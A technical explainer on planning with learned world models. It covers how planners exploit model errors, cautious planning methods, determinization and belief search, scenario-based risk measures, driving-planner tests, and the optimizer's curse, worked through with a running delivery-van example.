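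The paper constructs an example that reaches the worst case the guarantee covers. A machine earns a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks. One button is safe, and the other breaks the machine with probability δ at each press, but the model has the two buttons the wrong way round. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 101, always pressing the safe button earns 101 and always pressing the risky one earns 50.5, but the model predicts 50.5 for the safe button and 101 for the risky one.

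Most model errors cause a smaller loss than the bound allows, so the bound is not an estimate of the typical loss. The paper compares the two in small examples with three states and an effective horizon of 10.

| Model error δ | Largest reversal the bound allows | Largest actual reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 5.58 | none |
| 0.64 | 8.52 | 4.35 |
| 0.81 | 8.79 | 0.66 |

The model with the largest error had a much smaller reversal than the one with an error of 0.64. The loss depends on which predictions are wrong, and δ doesn't measure that. The theory also assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that always sees the full state, so it doesn't apply directly to robots with cameras.

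### Exploitation in experiments

To look for exploitation, Lutter and colleagues planned with learned models of five simulated machines and compared the results with planning in the simulator itself. In one task, a ball hangs from a cup by a string, and the agent has to swing the ball up and catch it in the cup. The planner sampled 200 action sequences at a time and simulated them in the learned model.

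When the researchers ran a fixed sequence of actions through the model, the ball and cup collided correctly. But the planner found sequences in which the ball passed through the bottom of the cup, and it often tried to carry them out. An ordinary test of the model could easily miss this fault, because it appears only for certain actions near the moment of collision. The planner found those actions because it was searching for whatever scored best.

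The researchers also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it received. A planner using the real simulator rarely overestimated the reward, while planners using learned models often did. The worst case was a humanoid robot, where the planner overestimated the reward at almost every step. Its plans showed the humanoid floating in mid-air, and none of the learned models could control it. On the other four machines, including the ball and cup, planners using learned models received only slightly less reward than the one using the simulator. Exploitation was therefore common but usually mild, except where the model was poor overall.

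A learned graph can mislead a planner in a similar way. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, built an agent that finds its way through simulated houses using camera images. It has no map, so it makes a graph from its own experience:

1. It stores images from places it has visited, and each image becomes a point in the graph.
2. A trained network estimates how many steps it takes to get from each image to every other one. The network learns this from a reward of −1 per step, which makes the value of a state equal to minus its distance from the goal.
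3. The agent draws an arrow wherever the estimated distance is below a limit.
4. It finds the shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* with all estimates set to zero.
5. A trained policy, which is good at reaching nearby places, takes the agent from one image on the path to the next.

With 1,000 images, the network must estimate about a million distances, many of them between places that never occurred together in training. If it wrongly rated one pair in a thousand as close, the graph would contain about 1,000 false shortcuts. Eysenbach and colleagues call such a shortcut a "wormhole" because a path that uses it would require the agent to jump between distant places.

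Underestimating a single travel time can make the search choose a bad route. In the road map from the explanation of A*, suppose someone enters the 25-minute track from the quarry to the ridge as 2.5 minutes. The route through the quarry then appears to take 8 + 2.5 + 14 = 24.5 minutes, so Dijkstra's algorithm chooses it, although it really takes 47. Overestimating a travel time usually does less harm, since the search can choose a route that avoids that arrow.

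A* would avoid this mistake because its straight-line distance estimates put any route through the quarry at 41 minutes or more, so it accepts the 38-minute route without checking the track. An independent lower limit can protect a planner from impossible shortcuts, but camera images do not provide one.

The evidence for wormholes in these experiments is indirect, because Eysenbach and colleagues did not count them. Averaging the estimates of several networks, which should remove many false shortcuts, raised the success rate by 10 to 20% for goals at least ten steps away. The researchers also compared their agent with an earlier one that searched a similar graph. Giving their agent the earlier one's policy made no difference, but their agent's distance estimates better predicted which places the policy could reach. This suggests that accurate distances explain most of their agent's advantage.

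The graph was very useful despite its errors. In houses not seen in training, the same policy reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away with graph search and less than 20% without it. For goals 20 steps away, the figures were 40% and nearly zero.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) found little sign of exploitation in the one task they checked. Their planner takes a few action sequences from a trained policy, improves each one slightly using the world model, carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. In Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright, predicted and actual returns stayed close over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers think this is probably because the planner looks only 15 steps ahead and replans at every step.

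They did not test that explanation by changing the horizon or the replanning and measuring the gap again. The agent also averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 on this task. The result shows that a planner can optimise against a learned model without greatly overestimating its results, but it covers only one model and one task, which may have offered few errors worth exploiting.

### Replanning and short rollouts

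Replanning limits the damage from accumulated errors, but it helps less against exploitation, because the agent plans again with the same faulty model. When the van reaches the junction, a planner that puts the closure rate at 2% still prefers the bridge to the hill road. In the ball-and-cup task, the planner replanned 100 times per simulated second and still tried to push the ball through the cup.

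Replanning also takes a lot of computation. TD-MPC2, a widely used planner, runs its world model 9,216 times before each action. Spieler and Behnke's planner needs only 15 predictions because it starts from a policy's output, but its performance depends on how good that policy is. When they used it with TD-MPC2's own rather weak policy, its average score on a set of humanoid tasks was 379, compared with 761 for TD-MPC2's usual planner.

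Keeping rollouts short also limits accumulated error. MBPO, a method Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a policy on simulated rollouts that start from states the agent has actually visited and often last only a few steps. At 99% accuracy per step, 95% of five-step rollouts contain no error, compared with 61% of 50-step rollouts.

A short rollout does not reach later consequences, so the agent has to rely on a value estimate for everything beyond it. If that estimate is wrong, shortening the horizon only moves the error from the model to the value estimate. Spieler and Behnke tested an earlier planner that looked just one step ahead, and on three of four tasks it scored lower than its policy did without planning. On a running task, the planner scored 591 and the policy alone scored 751. Their own planner, with a horizon of 15 steps, scored 836, but it differs from the earlier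 one in other ways too, so the horizon may not explain the whole difference. They also found that lengthening the horizon can reduce performance, especially beyond the length used to train the model.

### Making the planner more cautious

Planning with several models can be safer than planning with one. Researchers train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks' predictions tend to match where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little. A planner that averages the predictions is less likely to choose a bad plan because one network's prediction is too optimistic, since the others probably don't share that error.

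Lutter and colleagues found that, for one type of model, an ensemble doubled the reward in the ball-and-cup task and raised it by up to 20% in the other tasks that the models could solve. Using more than five networks brought little further gain. The computation for training and planning grows in proportion to the number of networks, and the researchers did not test whether a single network with the same total computation would do as well.

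They conclude that ensembles are not sufficient to prevent exploitation. The ball passed through the cup even in plans made with five networks. Networks trained on the same data can share a mistake, just as five analysts with the same summer records would all put the bridge's closure rate near 2%. Their close agreement would make the estimate look reliable.

A planner can also penalise plans that lead into unfamiliar situations. MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed in 2020, learns from a fixed set of recordings and measures how much the predictions of several models differ. Where they differ too much, it replaces the prediction with a low-reward final state.

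Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, used a graded penalty. They trained a second network to give a low "energy" to steps that resemble recorded ones and a high energy to unfamiliar ones. The planner then maximises

the sum over all steps of [ r − α·E ]

where r is the reward, E is the energy of the predicted step and α sets the strength of the penalty. They tested this on Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. After five episodes of training, a planner without the penalty found plans with high predicted rewards that fell apart in the real simulator. With the penalty, predictions and results stayed close and the plans worked better.

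In a separate test with models trained for 300 episodes, the penalty raised the average return from 10,955 to 13,052, but results varied widely, with standard deviations above 2,800 both with and without it. The penalty gave no improvement on three simpler tasks.

Penalties make an agent avoid good options that it hasn't tried. When Boney and colleagues trained agents from scratch, theirs learned Half-cheetah quickly, but other methods later overtook it. They suspect that it explored too little. Suppose the van's planner adds three minutes to any route it has rarely used. With the estimate of 2%, the bridge now scores 39.2 minutes, so the van takes the direct road. That is the right choice if the estimate is false, but if it is correct, the van loses 1.8 minutes a trip. Some learning methods, such as R-Max, therefore treat unfamiliar situations as promising so that the agent tries them.

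Spieler and Behnke found that the effect of a penalty can vary considerably. They added one, based on disagreement between value estimates, to two existing planners and tested them on eight humanoid tasks.

| Planner | Reach task | Average of the other seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 5,037 | 150 |
| TD-MPC2 with penalty | 399 | 133 |
| BMPC | 4,125 | 289 |
| BMPC with penalty | 2,279 | 370 |

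In the Reach task, the robot has to touch a random point with its left hand. The penalty ruined TD-MPC2's performance on this task and nearly halved the performance of BMPC, a related planner with a better policy. It improved BMPC's average on the other tasks. Each figure comes from only three trained agents, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the loss in the Reach task is too large to dismiss. The researchers used the same penalty strength for every task.

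An agent can also keep its original model and avoid actions whose results the model has predicted wrongly. In CMAX, an algorithm that Vemula and colleagues published in 2020, the agent compares each prediction with what happens. When a prediction fails, the planner heavily penalises that action in that state and looks for another way. If the map shows a road that no longer exists, the van discovers this once and then plans around it.

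Avoiding wrongly modelled actions requires no new model, and it guarantees that the agent will reach its goal if there is always a path without them. But the agent must experience each error, or one close to it, before it can avoid it, which is unacceptable if the first mistake destroys the robot. It may also give up useful actions because their effects differ from the prediction. The method suits environments where an action always has the same result. Permanently avoiding the bridge after one closure would be the right choice for the van if the bridge were closed 20% of the time, but not if it were closed only 2% of the time.

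### When people respond to the plan

A prediction can be accurate when the agent makes it and wrong once the agent acts on it, because people change their behaviour in response. The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem in 1976, in what became known as the Lucas critique. Economists were using relationships from past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, to predict the effects of new government policies. Lucas argued that these relationships depended on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy could change the relationship used to justify it.

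In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for the same problem in machine learning, where a model's predictions affect the data it predicts. As a simple example, suppose 1,000 drivers make the van's trip every morning. The direct road takes 30 + 0.02x minutes when x drivers use it, and the hill road takes 34 + 0.01y minutes when y drivers use it. At first 400 drivers take the direct road and 600 take the hill road, so the trips take the usual 38 and 40 minutes. A navigation service measures both times correctly and recommends the direct road to everyone.

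| Situation | Drivers on direct road | Direct road | Hill road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the service | 400 | 38 min | 40 min | 39.2 min |
| Everyone follows the first advice | 1,000 | 50 min | 34 min | 50 min |
| Everyone follows the updated advice | 0 | 30 min | 44 min | 44 min |
| Both roads equally fast | 467 | 39.3 min | 39.3 min | 39.3 min |

The service predicted 38 minutes, but the trip takes 50 because everyone followed its advice. If it updates its measurements and replans, it sends everyone to the hill road, and the next day it sends them all back. An ensemble would not help either, because every model trained on the original measurements would predict 38 minutes.

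The size of the error depends on how many people respond. If only 100 drivers moved from the hill road to the direct road, the direct road would take 40 minutes instead of 38. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the response is weak enough and certain other conditions hold, repeatedly retraining a model leads to predictions that remain correct after people respond, which they call performatively stable. In the example, the prediction is stable when 467 drivers take the direct road, because nobody can then save time by switching.

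A stable prediction may not produce the best result. The original split of 400 and 600 has the lowest possible average time, slightly below the stable split's. To find it, the service needs a world model that includes the number of drivers on each road and predicts how many will follow the service's advice.

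## Comparing actions across many simulated scenarios

Even a correct world model often gives only probabilities. The van's operator may know that the bridge is closed on 20% of days but not whether it is open this morning. The planner therefore has to choose an action that does well across several possible futures.

### Building the scenarios

A scenario assigns one outcome to each thing the agent is uncertain about. The van has two scenarios, bridge open and bridge closed. With 30 roads that are each open or closed, there are over a billion scenarios, so a planner has to work with a sample. It can draw outcomes from estimated probabilities, run a simulator with random inputs, or replay recorded days.

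Recorded days preserve the links between events. If two bridges each close on 20% of days, a generator that draws the closures independently will close both on 4% of days. If the same floods close both bridges, both are actually closed on 20% of days, and a plan that uses one as the backup for the other is much less reliable than it appears in the simulation.

To combine the scenarios, the planner can build a tree with two kinds of node. At a decision node it takes the best action, and at a chance node it averages over the outcomes. The order of the nodes depends on what the agent will know when it chooses. With the sign from the earlier example, the van learns the bridge's status on reaching the junction, so the chance node comes first and the junction's value is 36 minutes. If the van has to choose without knowing, the decision node comes first and the junction's value is 40 minutes, the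 lower of the two averages (40 and 47).

Engineers who design vehicle controllers call this structure a scenario tree. According to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), early robust planners searched for one fixed sequence of controls that would work under every possible disturbance. Such plans tend to be overcautious because they don't account for the vehicle's ability to observe what happens and react. Later planners let the plan branch for different disturbances, and often stop branching after the first few steps to keep the tree small. With three possible disturbances per step, a tree that stops branching after two steps has only nine endings, however long the plan is.

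*CoPlanner* (2025) describes a driving planner that samples several first segments and then several longer continuations for each. The car has to drive the same first segment in every scenario, and its plans diverge only afterwards. For example, if a pedestrian at the kerb might step out, the shared segment could be a slight slowdown, followed by either a stop or a return to full speed.

### A separate plan for each scenario

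Determinization is a simpler method. The planner fixes one scenario, finds the best plan as if it knew that scenario to be true, and repeats this for many scenarios. It then averages the results for each first action. Each scenario becomes a planning problem without uncertainty, which A* or a similar algorithm can solve quickly.

The next table applies determinization to the van. It includes a third option, in which, before leaving, the driver spends one minute phoning to find out whether the bridge is open.

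| First action | Best time if open (0.8) | Best time if closed (0.2) | Value by determinization | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct road | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Drive to the junction | 35, by the bridge | 40, by the hill road | 36 | 40 |
| Call, then choose | 36, by the bridge | 39, by the direct road | 36.6 | 36.6 |

Determinization sends the van by way of the junction, a route that appears to take 36 minutes. That estimate would be right if the junction had the sign. Without the sign, the planner has no more information at the junction than it had at the depot, so the van takes the hill road and arrives two minutes later than it would have by the direct road.

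The 36-minute figure combines two plans that the van cannot combine in practice, since it would have to turn one way on open days and the other way on closed days without knowing which was which. Researchers call this error strategy fusion, a term from Ian Frank and David Basin's work on the card game bridge, in which players cannot see all of each other's cards (*Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, 1996). In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, Frank and colleagues (1998) tested determinization on a large set of bridge problems from an expert text. Determinization solved 66% of the problems, while an algorithm they designed for hidden information solved over 95% and helped them find five errors in the book.

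The phone call is the best option in the table, but determinization never chooses it. In each scenario the planner treats the bridge's status as known, so the call only adds a minute. Reliable information that took no time to get would cut the mean from 38 minutes to 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 38 = 35.6, a saving of 2.4 minutes. The call takes one minute, so it saves 1.4. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes the same weakness in GIB, a program that plays the card game bridge. The method never suggests a play just to gather information. It tends to put off important decisions instead, as the van does when it drives to the junction.

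Determinization can also get the probabilities of the scenarios wrong. In card games, an opponent's earlier plays give clues about their hand. For example, a player who passes up an easy trick probably lacks the card to win it. A program that deals the hidden cards at random ignores these clues. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) lists this problem, called non-locality, and strategy fusion as the method's two main faults.

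Despite these faults, determinization has produced expert-level programs for the card games bridge and skat. It works well when the missing information will arrive soon anyway, or when the best action is much the same in every scenario. A planner can reduce strategy fusion by delaying the step at which it assumes full knowledge. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) proves that a long enough delay removes the error from any finite game. For the van, delaying that step until after the turn at the junction is enough.

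### Searching over beliefs

A planner can avoid strategy fusion by basing its choices only on what the agent will have observed. The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent never sees the true state. Instead, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation.

Suppose that the person who answers the driver's call is right nine times in ten. Out of 100 days, the bridge is open on 80, and the driver hears "open" on 72 of them. It is closed on 20, and the driver hears "open" on two of them. After hearing "open", the driver should put the chance of closure at 2/74, or 2.7%. The bridge is worth taking if that chance is below 5%, so the driver takes it. After hearing "closed", the driver takes the direct road. The mean is 37.98 minutes including the call, which makes the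 call barely worthwhile. If the person were right only eight times in ten, the chance of closure after "open" would be 5.9%. The driver would then take the direct road whatever the answer, and the call would waste a minute.

Computing beliefs exactly is too slow when there are many possible states. Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced POMCP, which represents a belief by a collection of sampled states called particles. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, but each node of the tree is a history of actions and observations instead of a state:

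1. Draw one particle at random and treat it as the true state for this simulation.
2. At each history already in the tree, choose an action with the UCB1 rule, using the average result and visit count stored for that history.
3. Pass the state and the action to a simulator, which returns a new state, an observation and a reward. Follow the branch for that observation.
4. On reaching a history that is not in the tree, add it and finish the simulation with a rollout.
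5. Update the averages and counts along the path, and store each simulated state with the history at which it occurred.
6. When time runs out, take the action with the best average and observe the real result. The matching history becomes the new root, and the states stored there become the new belief.

In the van's tree, simulations with the bridge open and simulations with it closed share the history "drove to the junction, saw nothing". POMCP stores one average time for each turn there. With enough simulations, these averages approach 47 minutes for the bridge and 40 for the hill road, so the junction gets its true value. A reliable phone call splits the simulations into two branches, "called, heard open" and "called, heard closed". The search can then choose a different route in each branch and find that the call is worthwhile.

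Silver and Veness prove that POMCP finds the best action in the long run if its belief is correct. POMCP also played well in a version of Pac-Man with hidden information and about 10⁵⁶ possible states. But it can run out of particles. An event of probability 0.001 has a 61% chance of appearing in none of 500 particles. If the agent then observes that event, no particle matches the observation and the agent has no belief to plan from. One remedy is to create new particles by adding noise to the old ones. Like UCT, POMCP can also be very slow to recover from misleading early results.

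*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) uses a fixed set of scenarios instead. Each scenario is a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine the outcome of every later chance event. The planner tries every sequence of actions in every scenario and puts all the results in one tree. Scenarios that give the agent the same observations share a node, so the planner must choose one action for all of them, which prevents strategy fusion.

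The tree is much smaller than a complete one. With three actions, ten possible observations and five steps, a complete tree has about 24 million endings, while 500 scenarios give at most 121,500. The search builds only part of this smaller tree. It computes an upper and a lower limit on the value of each node, and expands the parts where the gap between them matters most to the first decision.

With a fixed set of scenarios, the planner may choose a plan that works only in those scenarios. As with sparse sampling, a small sample may contain no closures, and the bridge plan then seems to take 35 minutes. Ye and colleagues counter this by maximising

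average value over the scenarios − λ × (number of decision points in the plan)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A fallback policy, such as taking the direct road, counts as zero decision points. With λ at two minutes, the bridge plan's two decisions raise its score from 35 to 39 minutes, so the van takes the direct road. The same penalty would also rule out the phone call, because that plan has three decision points. In the theory behind the method, the penalty shrinks as the number of scenarios grows, so a larger sample justifies a more elaborate plan.

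The researchers report good results with as few as 500 scenarios on some very large problems, and they ran the planner in real time on a self-driving golf cart among pedestrians. But in the worst case, the number of scenarios the planner needs grows exponentially with the horizon. The guarantee is much better when a simple plan is nearly as good as the best one.

### What to compare across scenarios

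All these methods maximise the average result, and an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose the bridge is closed on only 2% of days. The next table compares the routes by several measures, in minutes.

| Measure | Direct road | Hill road | Bridge | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38 | 40 | 36.2 | Bridge |
| Worst case | 38 | 40 | 95 | Direct road |
| Mean of the worst 10% of days | 38 | 40 | 47 | Direct road |
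| Mean of the worst 50% of days | 38 | 40 | 37.4 | Bridge |
| Largest regret | 3 | 5 | 57 | Direct road |

The mean is a sensible measure for an operator who makes thousands of ordinary deliveries. Over 1,000 trips, the bridge saves 30 hours, though about 20 parcels arrive an hour late. But if the van carries a transplant organ that must arrive within an hour, the direct road is the obvious choice.

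Judging actions by their worst case ignores probabilities, so a single far-fetched scenario can determine the choice. If the direct road takes 120 minutes in a storm and the hill road takes 119, a worst-case planner choosing between them would pick the hill road, and lose two minutes on every normal day to save one minute in the storm.

The average over the worst tail is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For the bridge, the worst 10% of days are the 2% when it is closed and another 8% when it is open, so the average is (0.02 × 95 + 0.08 × 35)/0.10 = 47 minutes. A smaller tail makes the planner more cautious. Here the direct road is better for any tail below 40%, and the bridge is better for any larger one.

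Regret is the difference between a plan's result and the best possible result in the same scenario. When the bridge is open, the direct road has a regret of 3 minutes, because the bridge would have taken 35. When the bridge is closed, choosing it has a regret of 57 minutes. Minimising the largest regret handles the storm better than choosing by the worst case, since the direct road's largest regret is one minute and the hill road's is two. Minimising the average regret always gives the same choice as minimising the mean travel time.

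### How many scenarios are enough

The number of scenarios needed depends on how precise the estimate must be. With a 20% chance of closure, trip times by the bridge have a standard deviation of 24 minutes. Estimating the mean to within one minute, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,200 independent scenarios. Estimating it to within nine minutes, the true gap between the bridge and the direct road, takes fewer than 30.

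Sampling rare events reliably takes far more scenarios. If an event has probability p, the chance that N independent scenarios all miss it is (1 − p)^N. An event with a probability of 0.001 is absent from 1,000 scenarios about 37% of the time, and from 3,000 about 5% of the time. Missing it matters more when its effect is large. An event that adds an hour to the trip changes the mean by only 0.06 minutes, but one that puts the van out of service for a week changes it by about ten minutes.

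If a planner's model includes a rare event, the planner can simulate it more often than it would occur. For example, it might close the bridge in half of its scenarios even though the true rate is 0.001, then weight each closed scenario by 0.002 and each open one by 1.998. The closure then appears in many scenarios, and the weighted average is still correct.

A different calculation applies when the plan has to meet a requirement with high probability, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The engineer Marco Campi and his co-authors developed the scenario approach for such problems. The planner draws N scenarios and finds the cheapest plan that meets the requirement in all of them. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) gives the resulting bound as

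P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

Here V is the probability that the chosen plan will break the requirement in a new scenario, ε is the largest acceptable value of V, d is the number of quantities the planner can adjust, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N.

Suppose the operator wants to promise customers the shortest delivery time that at least 95% of trips will meet. It records N independent trips and promises the time of the slowest. The operator is choosing only one quantity, so d = 1 and the bound reduces to (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.05 and 59 trips, the bound is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The operator can therefore be just over 95% confident that at most 5% of future trips will be late.

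A plan with more adjustable parts can fit the sample more closely, so it needs more scenarios. For a planner that sets ten accelerations, the same guarantee requires 311 scenarios. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes this approach, with each scenario being a possible sequence of disturbances over the whole horizon.

The bound requires the problem to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. If promises of 40 and 50 minutes are both safe, so is one of 45. Many driving decisions are not convex. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths runs into it. The theorem also requires a single best solution. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) shows that the approach can sometimes work without convexity. When there are only a few options, a simpler argument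 is enough. If the van has three routes and one of them meets the requirement in all 80 independent scenarios, the operator can be 95% confident that this route will fail at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee holds for any probability distribution, even one the planner does not know, but the scenarios must come from the distribution the plan will face. If drivers respond to the plan, as they did to the navigation service, scenarios from before their response do not meet this condition.

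### A driving planner in simulation and on the road

In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a planner on public roads in Las Vegas for Motional, a self-driving car company. The planner controls the car's speed along its lane. It simulates eight seconds ahead and can choose among five rates of change in acceleration at each simulated half-second, which gives about 150 billion possible sequences.

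Monte Carlo tree search runs 400 simulations and keeps up to 100 promising trajectories. The search penalises collisions, harsh movements, driving too close to the car ahead and straying from the speed limit. A second network, trained on 1,360 hours of expert human driving, then picks the trajectory that looks most like a human driver's. The search takes about 10 milliseconds on a laptop. With a trained policy for the rollouts, it took more than half a second, which exceeded the limit of 100 milliseconds.

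The planner tests many actions against a single prediction of the surrounding traffic. It assumes that every other vehicle will follow its most likely path and that nobody will react to what the car does. This is the same simplification as assuming that the bridge is open, although the planner replans many times a second and can correct its predictions as the traffic moves.

The researchers compared this planner, TreeIRL, with three others: the tree search without the human-likeness network; DriveIRL, which used the network to choose from a standard list of trajectories; and DriveIRL-Safe, which added a filter to remove dangerous trajectories. All four had at-fault collisions in about 1% of 7,051 simulated scenarios from recorded drives. The next table shows the results of harder simulations and the road tests.

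| Planner | Collisions in 134 hard cut-ins | Front collisions in 717 detailed simulations | Road miles | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 31% | 4% | 115.8 | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL | 34% | 5% | 64.3 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 16% | 3% | 87.9 | 6.8 |
| TreeIRL | 19% | 3% | 268.4 | 17.9 |

In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the lane a short distance ahead. Cut-ins mattered most but made up only 2% of the first set of scenarios, so the average collision rate of 1% hid a rate of 19% in cut-ins.

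The simulations poorly predicted how the planners would compare on the road. DriveIRL had less than twice as many front collisions as TreeIRL in the detailed simulations, but its safety driver had to take over about 12 times as often per mile. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL's improvement as close to two orders of magnitude, which fits only the takeovers caused by following the car ahead too closely. DriveIRL-Safe did slightly better than TreeIRL in the simulated cut-ins but needed more than twice as many takeovers per mile on the road.

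Part of the gap arises because the simulation counted collisions, while the real drives counted takeovers by a safety driver. Safety drivers take over when a situation looks dangerous, and when the researchers simulated these moments, many did not end in a collision. The simulated traffic also followed recorded paths without responding to the car. Because the two measures differ, the results are not enough to determine how much of the gap is due to errors in the simulator.

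TreeIRL had no takeovers for cut-ins in its 268 road miles. That is encouraging, but a planner that failed once every 90 miles would still have a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure.

### Events the generator never produces

These sample sizes are sufficient only if the generator can produce every event that matters. Suppose that on 2% of days a flood adds three hours to the direct road. The road's true mean time is then 38 + 0.02 × 180 = 41.6 minutes, which makes the hill road the better choice. A generator that varies only the condition of the bridge gives 38 minutes for the direct road in every scenario, so a larger sample only makes the operator more confident in the wrong figure.

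A stress test starts with an event, without estimating its probability. For example, someone adds a scenario by hand in which the direct road floods, then runs the plan through it. The test shows how common floods would have to be to change the decision, though not how often they happen. The direct road is two minutes faster than the hill road on a normal day and three hours slower in a flood, so the hill road is faster on average if floods happen on more than about 1.1% of days. The operator can then look for records that show whether floods are that common.

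Engineers can also have a computer search for scenarios where the plan fails. For a cut-in, the program might repeatedly adjust the other car's speed, distance and angle to reduce the safety margin. If one combination in a million leads to a crash, random sampling needs about three million scenarios for a 95% chance of finding it, while a guided search may need far fewer. The program that learned to beat KataGo was a search of this kind, and it found a weakness that ordinary games had not revealed. *SafePlanner* (2026), a paper on testing driving planners, cites work that uses evolutionary algorithms to generate critical situations, and other work that looks only for collisions the vehicle could have avoided. Without that restriction, a search can return mainly crashes that no driver could have prevented.

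The failures this kind of search finds are not a representative sample, so counting them doesn't give the crash rate. An engineer still has to estimate how likely each one is before deciding how much speed or comfort to give up to prevent it. The search also covers only the quantities someone chose to vary, so a program that adjusts only the speed and distance of other cars won't find a crash caused by a mattress falling off a lorry.

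An agent can still prepare for events that nobody listed. In Ye and colleagues' planner, the agent switches to its fallback policy when it observes something that appeared in none of the sampled scenarios. A designer could make that policy a controlled stop, which is often a reasonable response to an obstacle even when the car cannot identify it. The agent switches only if its sensors register something unusual. If the flood starts beyond the first bend of the direct road, the van will pass the depot's last turning before the flood is visible.

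## Why the highest-scoring plan tends to disappoint

A planner that tests a plan in a few hundred scenarios gets a score that is a little too high or a little too low. These errors matter more when the planner compares many plans and takes the one with the highest score, because a plan is more likely to be chosen if its score is too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each value with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. Smith and Winkler call the difference the expected disappointment, and it grows with the number of options.

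| Equally good plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Suppose the van's operator compares routes that all take 40 minutes, and that the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The best of 10 routes will seem to take about 34 minutes, and the best of 100 about 30.

The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest, because that option can win without a lucky error. The next table shows this for three options with evenly spaced true values, using figures from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). A mistake in their original simulation had understated the disappointment, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1.

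| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The curse does not always lead to a bad choice. If the planner knows nothing else about the options and all the errors are equally large, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The curse does harm when someone relies on the estimate itself, for example by promising customers a 34-minute delivery. It also does harm when some estimates are much less reliable than others, because the planner then tends to pick an option it has measured badly.

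### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The correction moves each estimate towards the average of similar options, and moves it further if the estimate is unreliable. When true values and errors are both normally distributed, the formula is

corrected estimate = m + w·(x − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

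Here x is the raw estimate, m is the average true value of such options, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in x.

Suppose routes across this town take 40 minutes on average, and their true mean times have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The operator has driven a new shortcut only a few times but has much better records for the ring road.

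| Route | Raw estimate | Error σ | Weight w | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 33 min | 6 min | 0.20 | 38.6 min |
| Ring road | 36 min | 2 min | 0.69 | 37.2 min |

The shortcut is three minutes faster on the raw estimates, but the ring road is faster on the corrected ones. A time of 33 minutes would be exceptional for this town, so luck on a few trips is the more likely explanation. If m, τ and σ are correct, the corrected estimate of the winning route is right on average, because it accounts for the chance that luck produced the good score.

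The result depends heavily on those inputs. If the true means had a standard deviation of 10 minutes instead of 3, the corrected estimates would be 34.9 minutes for the shortcut and 36.2 for the ring road, and the shortcut would win. The operator can estimate this spread from the data, since the variance of the raw estimates is the variance of the true means plus the variance of the errors. If many routes with σ = 6 have raw estimates with a variance of 45, the true means have a variance of about 45 − 36 = 9, so τ is about 3. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis also uses the whole group to learn about each option. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used it, as did a similar paper a year later.

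The formula also assumes that the errors are random. If the operator timed the shortcut only during the school holidays, every timed trip was faster than usual for the same reason, and σ does not include that error.

### Why more search finds systematic errors

Random errors differ from one measurement to the next, so new measurements reveal when a plan scored highest by luck, but they don't reveal systematic errors, which recur every time. The type of error also determines whether a larger search is worthwhile.

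If the true values of the plans and the errors in their scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of the highest-scoring plan's apparent lead over a typical plan is real.

| Plans compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The disappointment grows with the size of the search, but so does the true value of the chosen plan. With random errors of this kind, looking at more plans never makes the choice worse.

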